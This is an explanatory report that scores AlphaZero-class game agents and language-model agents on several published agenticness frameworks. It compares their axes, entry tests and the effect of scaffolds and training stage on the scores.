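# Scoring AlphaZero-class game agents and language-model agents on published scales of agenticness

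## The two kinds of system and the idea of grading agency

Broadly defined, an AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Since 2023, several research groups have treated agency as a matter of degree, scoring systems on axes such as how complex their goals are, how far ahead they plan and how little human direction they need. The overall property is often called *agenticness*, and a system's separate scores on these axes make up its *agentic profile*.

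Most of this work concerns *language-model agents*, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that they can act over many steps. *AlphaZero-class game agents*, an older family of systems, fit the loose definition just as well. They learn a game largely by playing it and pick moves with a neural network and a search. The family includes DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero.

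### How an AlphaZero-class agent learns and plays

For decades, strong chess programs combined a search through possible continuations with an evaluation function that scored how good each position looked. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it. Human experts built the evaluation function by hand from weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

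AlphaZero also searches and evaluates, but it learns its evaluation instead of using one written by people. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and no other knowledge of the game. The rules determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won at the end. The program learns everything else by playing against itself, choosing moves at random at first.

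An AlphaZero-class agent is built around a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose parameters change during training. The network takes a board position and returns a set of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a single number *v*, the expected result of the game, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

Before every move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations and averages how good they look. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each simulated line of play starts at the current position and at each step takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has so far reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is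 the network's own probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path with that value.

The network's initial probabilities guide the search, but a bad result can redirect it. For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3, and take the constant of proportionality as 1 and every starting average as 0. The first simulation follows A. If the network then values the resulting position at −0.2, the sum for A becomes −0.2 + 0.6/2 = 0.1, while the sum for B is still 0.3, so the second simulation follows B. When the search ends, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

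When the game is over, the rules supply the result *z*. Each position from the game then serves as a training example, paired with *z* and with the search's final move probabilities, **π**. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small to limit overfitting. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network proposes unaided, so training the network to match the search improves it. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The method's only specified goal is the game result, *z*, which the designers took from the rules.

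AlphaZero's relatives differ in what they start with. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the networks of the earliest, AlphaGo, on expert human games and then on self-play. One network proposed moves and another judged positions. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and merged the two networks. It predicted the probability of winning, which suits Go, whereas AlphaZero predicts the expected result so that draws can count. MuZero also does without the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) had it learn an internal model that predicts rewards, values and move probabilities for a sequence of hypothetical actions, and the search runs inside that model. The model's internal states need not resemble the real board as long as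 they yield good predictions. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is also a neural network, but its training starts from text. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. The pretrained model continues any passage plausibly but follows instructions only erratically. To improve this, people or other models compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to tasks with a checkable outcome, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. AlphaZero learns entirely through reinforcement learning, whereas a language model first learns from text that people have written.

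In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 from Google.

A model alone is not an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the bare model as a stateless inference engine, which takes a prompt, returns a response and carries nothing over to the next call. An agent embeds such a model in a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The software that supplies the loop, the tools and the memory is the *scaffold*.

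For example, a user might ask for a function that decides whether a given year is a leap year and passes the tests in a certain folder. The scaffold assembles a text containing its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the request. From this the model produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies a new file and its contents. The scaffold creates the file and adds a confirmation to the text. The model then produces a call to run the tests. One fails because the function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and 1900 was not one. The scaffold adds the error message to the text. With the failure now in its input, the model produces a correction for century years and another call to run the tests, which pass. The model then produces an ordinary message to the user with no tool call, and the loop stops.

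The model only produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions, and the growing record provides continuity between steps. The agent receives its goal in words at the start of the run, whereas AlphaZero's goal is set before training begins. AlphaZero identifies bad moves by trying them in a simulated tree before committing to one. The coding agent in the example changed a real file, ran it and learned from the error message that the step was bad, although a language model can also reason at length before it acts.

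The loop dates back to at least 1994. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) quotes a description from that year of the "softbot", a program that issued commands to a computer system, some to act on it, such as by moving or compressing files, and others to find out where it was and what was there. Foster regards the open-ended form as new. Contemporary agents can put together a course of action from a goal stated in ordinary language, using tools that come with only a verbal description, and their designers need not supply an explicit model of how each action changes the situation. AlphaZero clearly belongs with the older systems by that test, because its designers supplied such a model in the form of the rules. MuZero is a less clear case because it learns a substitute for the rules, though it still cannot take a new goal in words.

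### From yes or no to more and less

Researchers argued over what counts as an agent long before language models. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The definition is so broad that, as the chapter points out, a pocket calculator could pass as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", though this analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Russell and Norvig meant the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to sort everything into agents and non-agents.

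Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, argued that every program is an agent if its environment is whatever provides input and receives output. They proposed a stricter definition, under which an agent acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in ways that can affect what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, because it runs once and its output does not normally alter its next input. They still counted a thermostat as an agent, but placed it at the low end of a range that has humans at the high end.

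Wooldridge and Jennings separated two uses of the word. In the weak notion an agent has four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some communication language;
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes;
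- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The stronger notion adds that the designers conceive or build the system in terms that usually apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first discussion of agenticness as a spectrum. This is generous, because they present two usages, one more demanding than the other, but no way to compare how much autonomy or social ability systems have. A better candidate for an early ordering is one they quote from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which first-order intentional systems have beliefs and desires, second-order systems also have beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, and so on.

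Definitions that list required properties can give different answers about a system like AlphaZero. It is an agent under the textbook definition because it perceives a position and acts on it. But it arguably falls short of even the weak notion of agency, because it has no communication language unless moves on a board count as one. The difference is only over which properties the definition requires, not over any facts about the program. Franklin and Graesser came close to resolving this by treating each property, such as learning, mobility or communication, as a separate dimension and classifying agents by the combination they had. They still treated each property as either present or absent, whereas a graded account allows each dimension more than two values.

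That step became common in 2023, as language models gradually gained agent capabilities such as running code, browsing the web and reasoning step by step. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from that year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear line between "agents" and models such as GPT-4. They defined agenticness by how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision" and split it into several components. They wanted safety practices that become relevant as a system's agenticness rises. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reviewed existing definitions and also favoured a spectrum. Bent's proposal combines a threshold with a graded scale. A system must meet minimum requirements to count as an agent, and only then does it receive a level on each of five dimensions.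 This combination matters to anyone who has to write a rule that either applies to a system or does not.

### Game players on a scale meant for language models

Reinforcement-learning textbooks call the learner that chooses actions the agent and everything outside it the environment, so AlphaZero is an agent by definition. Many people now use the word only for systems built on large language models (LLMs). Bent quotes Anthropic, which defines agents as systems in which "LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and the software company LangChain, which says an agent "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". AlphaZero doesn't meet either definition, however it behaves, because it has no language model. Bent objects that definitions centred on language models overlook much of the agent research in AI.

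Graded accounts have some of the same slant. Kapoor and colleagues list factors that make a system more agentic under existing definitions, including being instructed in natural language and having control flow driven by a language model. A scorer who used these factors as axes would partly decide the comparison in favor of language-model agents before examining either system.

Shavit and colleagues include game players more readily, even though their white paper is mainly about language models. In a footnote they call Deep Blue one of the "earlier generations of agentic AI systems", which did not explicitly reason through language. They give no scores, but the remark is consistent with the rest of their account, since a chess program takes actions that consistently serve a goal over the length of a game, and nobody specifies its moves beforehand. To illustrate what a more complex environment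 means, they compare a program that plays only chess with one that plays any board game expertly. If Deep Blue belongs on the scale, with an evaluation that people tuned by hand, AlphaZero presumably does too.

With both kinds of system on the scale, two questions remain open. The first is which kind scores higher on each axis, and the answer may differ between axes. The second is whether those separate scores support ranking one kind as more agentic overall.

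## Choosing a published scale

The answers to both questions depend on which scale the scorer uses. A program that very consistently pursues one fixed goal gets a high score for doing so on one published framework and no credit on another, and on a third it may not count as an agent at all. Five frameworks are general enough to cover both game agents and language-model agents. They were designed for different purposes, and their axes reflect those purposes.

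### The five frameworks

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate the harms of machine-learning systems instead of only reacting to them. They use the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

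- *underspecification*, meaning how far the system can accomplish a goal when nobody has specified concretely how;
- *directness of impact*, meaning how far its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- *goal-directedness*, meaning how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- *long-term planning*, meaning how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to achieve a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

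Chan and colleagues define no levels of agenticness. They explain "more agentic" by comparing two ways of compiling a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the literature on its own, which the web-browsing model WebGPT could already do to some extent.

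Shavit and colleagues addressed a different practical problem, which was how a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user should divide responsibility for preventing harm from agentic systems, since each can prevent some of it. The white paper divides agenticness into four components, also without levels, and illustrates each by comparing two systems. *Goal complexity* covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. *Environmental complexity* increases with the number of domains, interested parties and external tools involved, and with how long the system has to operate. *Adaptability* is how well the system reacts to the unexpected. A human customer-service representative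 is more adaptable than a rule-based program. *Independent execution* is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention. A car that can sometimes drive itself has more of it than one that always needs a driver.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophy paper that appeared in print in 2025, Dung asks which AI systems are agents. Dung's account of agency has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (similar to directness of impact), planning, and intentionality (here, the ability to act for reasons). Dung mostly distinguishes two grades, minimal and high. The account also covers living things, so bacteria count as minimally goal-directed and cats as highly autonomous.

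In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They concede that not every definition mentions generality. Each property has levels from 0 to 5. The autonomy levels are adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. The efficacy level comes from a grid that combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people.

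Bent wanted researchers to stop using one word for different things. The five dimensions are environmental interaction, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy, each graded as threshold, intermediate or advanced. Bent gave only qualitative criteria and called for measurable ones. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) began to supply them by collecting existing metrics and benchmarks for each dimension.

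### How the axes correspond

The table compares the frameworks by the property each axis measures. "Within" means the property is part of a broader axis, and "entry test" means the property helps determine whether a system is an agent.

| Property | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pursuit of a goal | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Goal-directedness | Entry test only | Entry test only |
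| How demanding the goals are | None | Goal complexity | None | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behavior |
| Freedom to choose the means | Underspecification | Assumed | None | Within autonomy | Within autonomy |
| Planning ahead | Long-term planning | Within environmental complexity | Planning | Within goal complexity | Within goal-directed behavior |
| Running without human direction | Within directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
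| Effect on the world | Directness of impact | None | Efficacy | Efficacy | Entry test, partly environmental interaction |
| Difficulty of the environment | None | Environmental complexity | None | None | Environmental interaction |
| Breadth of tasks | None | Within goal complexity and environmental complexity | None | Generality | None |
| Coping with the unexpected | None | Adaptability | Within autonomy | None | Within autonomy and learning |
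| Improving through experience | None | None | Within autonomy | None | Learning and adaptation |
| Keeping track of things over time | None | None | None | None | Temporal coherence |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | Intentionality | None | None |

The correspondence is approximate, and some of the matches are disputable. For example, Bent pairs independent execution with directness of impact, as two names for achieving goals autonomously, but the two can differ. A program that runs unattended every night and produces a report for staff has high independent execution. Its directness of impact is low, because it affects the world only through people who may or may not act on the report.

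*Autonomy* is the most misleading axis name because the scales define it differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Bent uses it similarly but emphasizes recovering from errors and handling surprises. Dung considers a system minimally autonomous if it can start acting on its own, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. By Dung's definition, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with some autonomy because it composes its answers independently. AlphaZero's self-taught evaluation of positions counts towards high autonomy for Dung but is irrelevant to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy axis.

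The same number can also mean different things on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed agents, requires at least "intermediate" autonomy, which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The index equates this with level 2 on another scale, whose levels describe the user's role, from operator to observer. An autonomy score is therefore of little use unless the scorer names the scale.

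*Goal complexity* also has several meanings. Shavit and colleagues consider how difficult the goal is for a human and how many different goals the system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look mainly at structure, such as whether the goal breaks down into subgoals that the system must balance and order. Bent's closest axis measures how well a system forms, coordinates and revises its goals. Beating a world champion at Go is very difficult for a human, but it is a single goal, and the program never revises it. AlphaZero can therefore score high or low on "goal complexity" depending on which definition the scorer uses.

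Two frameworks have conflicting criteria for *goal-directedness*. Chan and colleagues consider a system more agentic if it acts as if built for a particular quantifiable objective. Bent requires goals that adapt to the environment and contrasts them with "fixed optimization targets". AlphaZero's pursuit of a single objective therefore helps it on Chan and colleagues' scale but could disqualify it on Bent's.

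Six properties have their own axis in only one framework. Only Chan and colleagues have an axis for underspecification, only Shavit and colleagues for adaptability, and only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for generality. Bent's *temporal coherence* covers memory and the continuous updating of a system's picture of its situation, which Bent regards as a foundation for long tasks but distinct from pursuing goals. Bent is also the only one with an axis for *learning and adaptation*. Dung treats learning as part of autonomy, and adaptability in Shavit and colleagues means reacting well to a new situation, which a system can do without improving over time. The sixth property, Dung's *intentionality*, is the most demanding axis in the table. Dung treats a system as an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

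The table makes the axes specific to Bent and Dung look more unusual than they are. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, surveyed accounts of agency in philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI and reduced them to eight dimensions. These include learning, temporal coherence and reflexivity, which means reflecting on one's own preferences, goals and reasons. Crook's temporal coherence includes coordinating earlier and later actions, which other frameworks call planning, so the names again need care.

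### Entry tests

Some frameworks begin with a test that a system must pass before it gets any score. Dung's test is lenient and requires only minimal goal-directedness, which a system has if attributing goals to it helps people predict, understand or control its behavior. The pocket calculator, which could count as an agent under the textbook definition, fails because saying that it wants correct answers explains nothing further. A chess program passes because its play can be easier to understand if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen. Language models also pass, based on the goal of predicting text accurately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel exclude only systems that have no goal or cannot influence any environment.

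Bent's test is stricter. The system must change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and observable way. It must keep and update some representation of its environment's state, and the representation must persist between interactions. It must also pursue objectives by planning and acting over several steps, with goals that adapt to the environment.

Bent does not discuss AlphaZero, but AlphaZero probably meets the requirement of a lasting effect. Each move changes the board for the rest of the game, and the opponent can see the change. Bent allows for abstract environments and gives fairly high marks for environmental interaction to the Smallville agents, characters that a language model controls in a simulated town. If changes inside a simulation count for them, changes on a board should count too, even if they end with the game and affect nothing outside it.

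AlphaZero probably also qualifies as state-aware, because the program updates the position after every move and bases its choices on it. The network alone would fail, since it evaluates whatever position it receives and retains nothing, but the whole program includes the record of the game. The result is less clear if "between interactions" means between games, because nothing carries over from one game to the next once training has ended.

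AlphaZero may fail the goal requirement. It plans over several steps, but its only objective is the result of the game, and no event on the board can change that objective, so its optimization target is clearly fixed. Read literally, Bent's requirement excludes AlphaZero, one of the best-known agents in reinforcement learning.

Bent's examples support a looser reading. A robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, with threshold-level goal-directed behavior, although it has a single cleaning objective and adapts only in simple ways, such as driving around obstacles and returning to its charger. Another threshold example is an inventory system that keeps its core goal but changes its approach when storage fills up or an urgent order arrives. AlphaZero does the same after each of its opponent's moves, so it is hard to see why it should not meet the threshold if the vacuum cleaner does.

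Unlike AlphaZero, a plain chatbot has no fixed target, since a user can give it a new aim in every message. But according to Bent, simple chatbots typically have no meaningful effect on their environment, keep no persistent representation of its state, and react to each message without pursuing a goal. A chatbot and AlphaZero could therefore both fall short of being agents, for almost entirely different reasons.

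Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case. Depending on the implementation, they may qualify if their tools have a real effect, they maintain a clear representation of the state, and their behavior is goal-directed "beyond simple pattern matching". The coding agent that wrote the leap-year function probably passes, since it left a file behind, kept a growing record of what had already happened, and changed its approach when a test failed. However, its goal for that run was to pass a given set of tests, which is as fixed as winning a game. A scorer who excludes AlphaZero for having a fixed goal should therefore doubt this run too, unless adapting the means to a fixed goal is enough, in which case AlphaZero should be allowed the same. The two systems differ in that the coding agent can be given a different goal in its next run, but that difference seems to belong under generality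 or goal complexity, not in an entry test.

Chan and colleagues set no formal entry test, but they exclude many factory robots outright. They write that these robots are highly autonomous yet "do not have agency", because they operate strictly within a factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product on the line. This fits awkwardly with a graded account, where one would expect a low score instead of none. Crook plots an industrial robot on the same chart as a human, a bacterium and a modern AI system, though only with rough, illustrative values.

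AlphaZero has some agency under the definitions of the four characteristics, which are a better guide than the single example of the factory robot. If the robot is ruled out because it operates within a strictly confined space, AlphaZero should be too, since its moves affect only the game. But confinement is not one of the four characteristics. A typical factory robot would score low on underspecification anyway, because it repeats movements that engineers have laid out in detail, whereas nobody tells AlphaZero which moves to make.

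People who compile lists of agents use much more concrete tests. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) drew on the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to select 67 systems for *The AI Agent Index*. They excluded systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o and those that could not perform a diverse range of tasks in an open-ended way. The second test concerns generality, which is not one of the four characteristics. For the following year's index, Staufer and colleagues required autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. In practice, a system had to be reliably capable of at least three autonomous tool calls and have write access to a computer.

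AlphaZero fails this test. It examines many continuations before every move but makes no tool calls. That result is reasonable for a catalogue of general-purpose products that people can use today, but it is weak evidence of how agentic AlphaZero is.

### Which purpose each scale suits

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is the strongest candidate for governance, because a regulator can attach duties to its levels. For example, they suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system with restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They also publish profiles of AlphaGo, two language-model systems and a self-driving car, which a scorer can use to check new scores. The numbered levels are less precise than they look. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy values as heuristics that need refinement. Lassiter and Bent point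 out that the generality levels depend on how many tasks an agent has "mastered", but the scale gives no criterion for mastery. They propose borrowing one from behavioral research, where practitioners look at how accurately someone performs and how often they reach that standard.

The account from Chan and colleagues suits someone who wants to know where harm could come from as systems change. It has no levels, but a scorer can often still judge which of two systems has more of a characteristic. The lack of levels becomes a problem when someone wants to set a threshold or score a single system on its own. The white paper by Shavit and colleagues also has no levels, but its components connect more directly to practical questions, such as whether a company should let a system act without approval.

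Dung's account is the best fit for philosophical questions, including whether agency contributes to moral status and when AI systems might seek power. Dung argues that a good account of agency should not depend on how a system came into being or what it is made of. This helps when comparing a search-based program with a language model, because the definitions are not based on either design. Dung also wants the dimensions to be open to empirical study. In Dung's example, knowing that AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo search is enough to know that it has some ability to plan. But the account has little more than a minimal and a high grade, so very different systems can get the same score.

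Bent's framework is for researchers who need to say which aspect of agenticness they have tested. Lassiter and Bent make it more useful for evaluation, but many of the metrics they collect assume a language model. One is an efficiency score that adds up the tokens (fragments of text) a system generates and its tool calls, weighted by a conversion factor, and divides the total by the number of tasks completed. A lower score is better. AlphaZero generates no tokens and calls no tools, so it would get a perfect but meaningless score of zero. The *goal completion rate*, the percentage of tasks in which a system achieves its goal, works for both kinds of system once evaluators decide how to count a draw.

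How widely others use a framework also matters if the scores will be compared with theirs. Raji and Bashir (2026) found 21 peer-reviewed papers for their review of the field, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, including Bent and the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues. Practice can change quickly. The first of the two agent indexes relied on Chan and colleagues, while the second also drew on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for its criteria.

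Newer scales tend to serve narrower purposes. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates self-directed behavior from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for when a user has engaged the system and once for when it is idle. To reach level 4 in the idle band, a system has to remain active after the scorer removes every prompt, schedule and outside event. Three task agents averaged 2.29 to 2.43 while engaged and 0.57 to 1.86 while idle. The only system to pass the idle test was Airi, a companion program. Presgraves developed Airi and was its only rater, so someone else needs to confirm its score. The idle band would add little to this comparison, since AlphaZero does nothing unless someone starts a game and the task agents did only what their users had scheduled.

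*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) organizes systems by delegated authority, temporal persistence and environmental coupling, which is how directly their actions affect software, social processes or the physical world. Delegated authority is what a system has permission to change, so an operator could change the system's score without changing its abilities. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as dimensions of agency, which are meant to keep it separate from intelligence. It shows that a governance scale can include how strongly a system holds to its goals.

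### How the choice favors one kind of system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no axis for strength of goal-directedness. Once a system has a goal, its score for goals depends on how complex the goal is. AlphaZero therefore gets no extra credit for training and searching in service of a single objective, and its narrowness lowers its score because generality is one of only four axes. Language-model agents get full credit for the range of things they can do, and no axis directly measures whether they sometimes drift from the task.

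Chan and colleagues' scale favors AlphaZero more than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's does. Goal-directedness is one of its four characteristics, defined in terms of a quantifiable objective, which AlphaZero has in an unusually pure form. The scale also has no axis for generality. If a developer extended a Go program to book flights as well, with the same degree of planning and human involvement in both activities, its generality would rise on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but its score on Chan and colleagues' scale might not change.

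Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities. Yet their goal complexity includes the range of goals, and their environmental complexity includes working across domains, so a narrow system can score lower on both. Dung's dimensions are more favorable to game agents. None of them measures breadth, and Dung's example of minimal autonomy among artificial systems is a game-playing reinforcement-learning agent. A game agent's result on Bent's scale depends heavily on how the scorer interprets the entry test.

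Scales can reasonably differ on whether to count generality. A regulator has good reason to count it, since a system that works in many domains can cause trouble in many domains, and a philosopher may have equally good reason to leave it out. The danger is choosing a scale after seeing which system it ranks higher. A scorer with a definite purpose can avoid this by choosing the scale that fits that purpose and accepting what it omits.

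Someone who only wants to compare the two kinds of system has no such purpose to decide which scale to use, and is better off taking axes from several frameworks and stating whose definition each one follows. Some axes then need to be removed because they overlap. Dung holds that the dimensions beyond minimal goal-directedness are conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any one of them and low on the rest. Bent describes dimensions that influence one another, and the overlaps get worse when the axes come from different authors. For instance, a scorer who took long-term planning from Chan and colleagues and goal complexity from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could reward the same long plan twice, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept plan length as a rough measure of goal complexity.

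## Fixing the system to be scored

A scorer who has chosen a set of axes still has to decide what to score. "AlphaZero" can mean a learning method, a trained network or a program playing a match, and "Claude" can mean a model that only returns text or a product that edits files. These would score differently on those axes, so two people could score the same name and disagree without either making a mistake.

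### What "AlphaZero" can refer to

In its broadest sense, AlphaZero is an algorithm for learning board games. Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate instance for each game from random parameters. As Plaat notes, a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Anyone who credits AlphaZero with three games is scoring the algorithm, because the trained program that beat Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs, plays only chess.

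Even a single instance changes during training. Developers save the network's parameters at intervals, such as every 1,000 training steps for AlphaGo Zero. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) treats each saved version as an agent with its own level of skill. AlphaZero's chess instance overtook Stockfish after about 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

The player also consists of both the network and a tree search. The network can play alone by picking the move it rates most probable, but it is much weaker that way. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A player rated 400 Elo higher than an opponent should score about ten times as many points. Without the search, the program also no longer explicitly compares continuations, which removes much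 of the evidence that it plans.

The amount of search matters too. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero had one minute per move on a machine with four specialized chips. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million per move. With a tenth of a second per move, the same network examines far fewer positions and plays worse.

A program in a match also depends on people. When Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo's autonomy, they took into account the humans who started and ended games, dealt with technical problems and made sure play followed tournament rules. Engineers set up self-play training, but the program did not need an operator for each training game.

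### What "Claude" can refer to

A chat window gives the bare model a record of the conversation and a user who reads each reply. A scaffold can add tools, and its permissions determine which ones the model may use without asking. Several such agents can also work as a team.

Shavit and colleagues link gains in agenticness to specific additions: step-by-step reasoning helps with strategy, running code with independent execution, and browsing the web with adaptability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make similar links on their own axes. For example, memory increases goal complexity because the agent can carry out a sequence of actions over time, and advanced reasoning can increase both goal complexity and autonomy. They warn that a single model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold.

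In their examples, they scored ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Claude scored higher on three of the four axes. Because both the model and the tools differ, the comparison cannot show how much the tools contributed. Measuring that would require scoring each model with and without tools.

Coding tests give some idea of how much the scaffold can affect a score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of almost 30 percentage points. By comparison, the thirty best submissions, across all models, were within 9 points of one another. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because the teams also differed in effort. A scaffold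 can also change while keeping the same name. Three submissions that paired the same named scaffold with the same model on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more controlled test that changed only the scaffold's strategy setting. GPT-4o's average score on a set of customer-service tasks moved by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. This estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, and chance variation between runs was about half as large as that shift.

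A model can also get the same total score with two scaffolds but succeed on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code. The outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, and because the totals were equal, each scaffold must have succeeded on six tasks where the other failed.

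All this suggests scoring a model and its scaffold as a unit, and there is statistical support for this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far rankings on 22 agent benchmarks reflect lasting differences rather than accidents of the test, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. Rankings of model-scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most about 0.1, because the benchmarks test each model in too few scaffolds.

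Hardy and colleagues also treat one model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. This is sensible, since Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs. Scorers use benchmark accuracy as evidence for several axes of agenticness, so anything that changes accuracy can also change the profile.

A product's autonomy level also depends on how people use it. Staufer and colleagues found that one product can operate at level 1 in ordinary chat, where the user directs everything, and at levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode. Similarly, on business platforms, a customer configures an agent by hand with limited AI help, but the finished agent may then respond to incoming emails with no human involvement.

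The widest boundary includes a whole team of agents, or even the people around them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes an agentic system as an interaction between humans, agents and their environment. A team can have a profile that none of its members has. If one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third tests it, the team pursues a goal with several subgoals while each member has one narrow job. A member that follows another agent's instructions has little autonomy, even if the team runs for days without a human.

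### Training and play

The choice of time period affects the learning score most. During training, AlphaZero updated its network continually as it played and went from random moves to beating Stockfish in four hours. For the matches, Silver and colleagues used fully trained instances, which no longer learned from their games. Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, also plays without learning. According to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), its training ended on 15 February 2021, but the program remained available. Someone who beats it can try the same strategy again, because it does not learn from its defeats.

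The lowest level of Bent's learning axis covers systems that improve through periodic batches of training, and the intermediate level covers those that learn while they operate. The advanced level adds, among other things, transferring knowledge between areas. AlphaZero in training plausibly reaches the intermediate level, since it learns while it plays but cannot transfer that knowledge to another game. It does not reach even the lowest level when its parameters are frozen.

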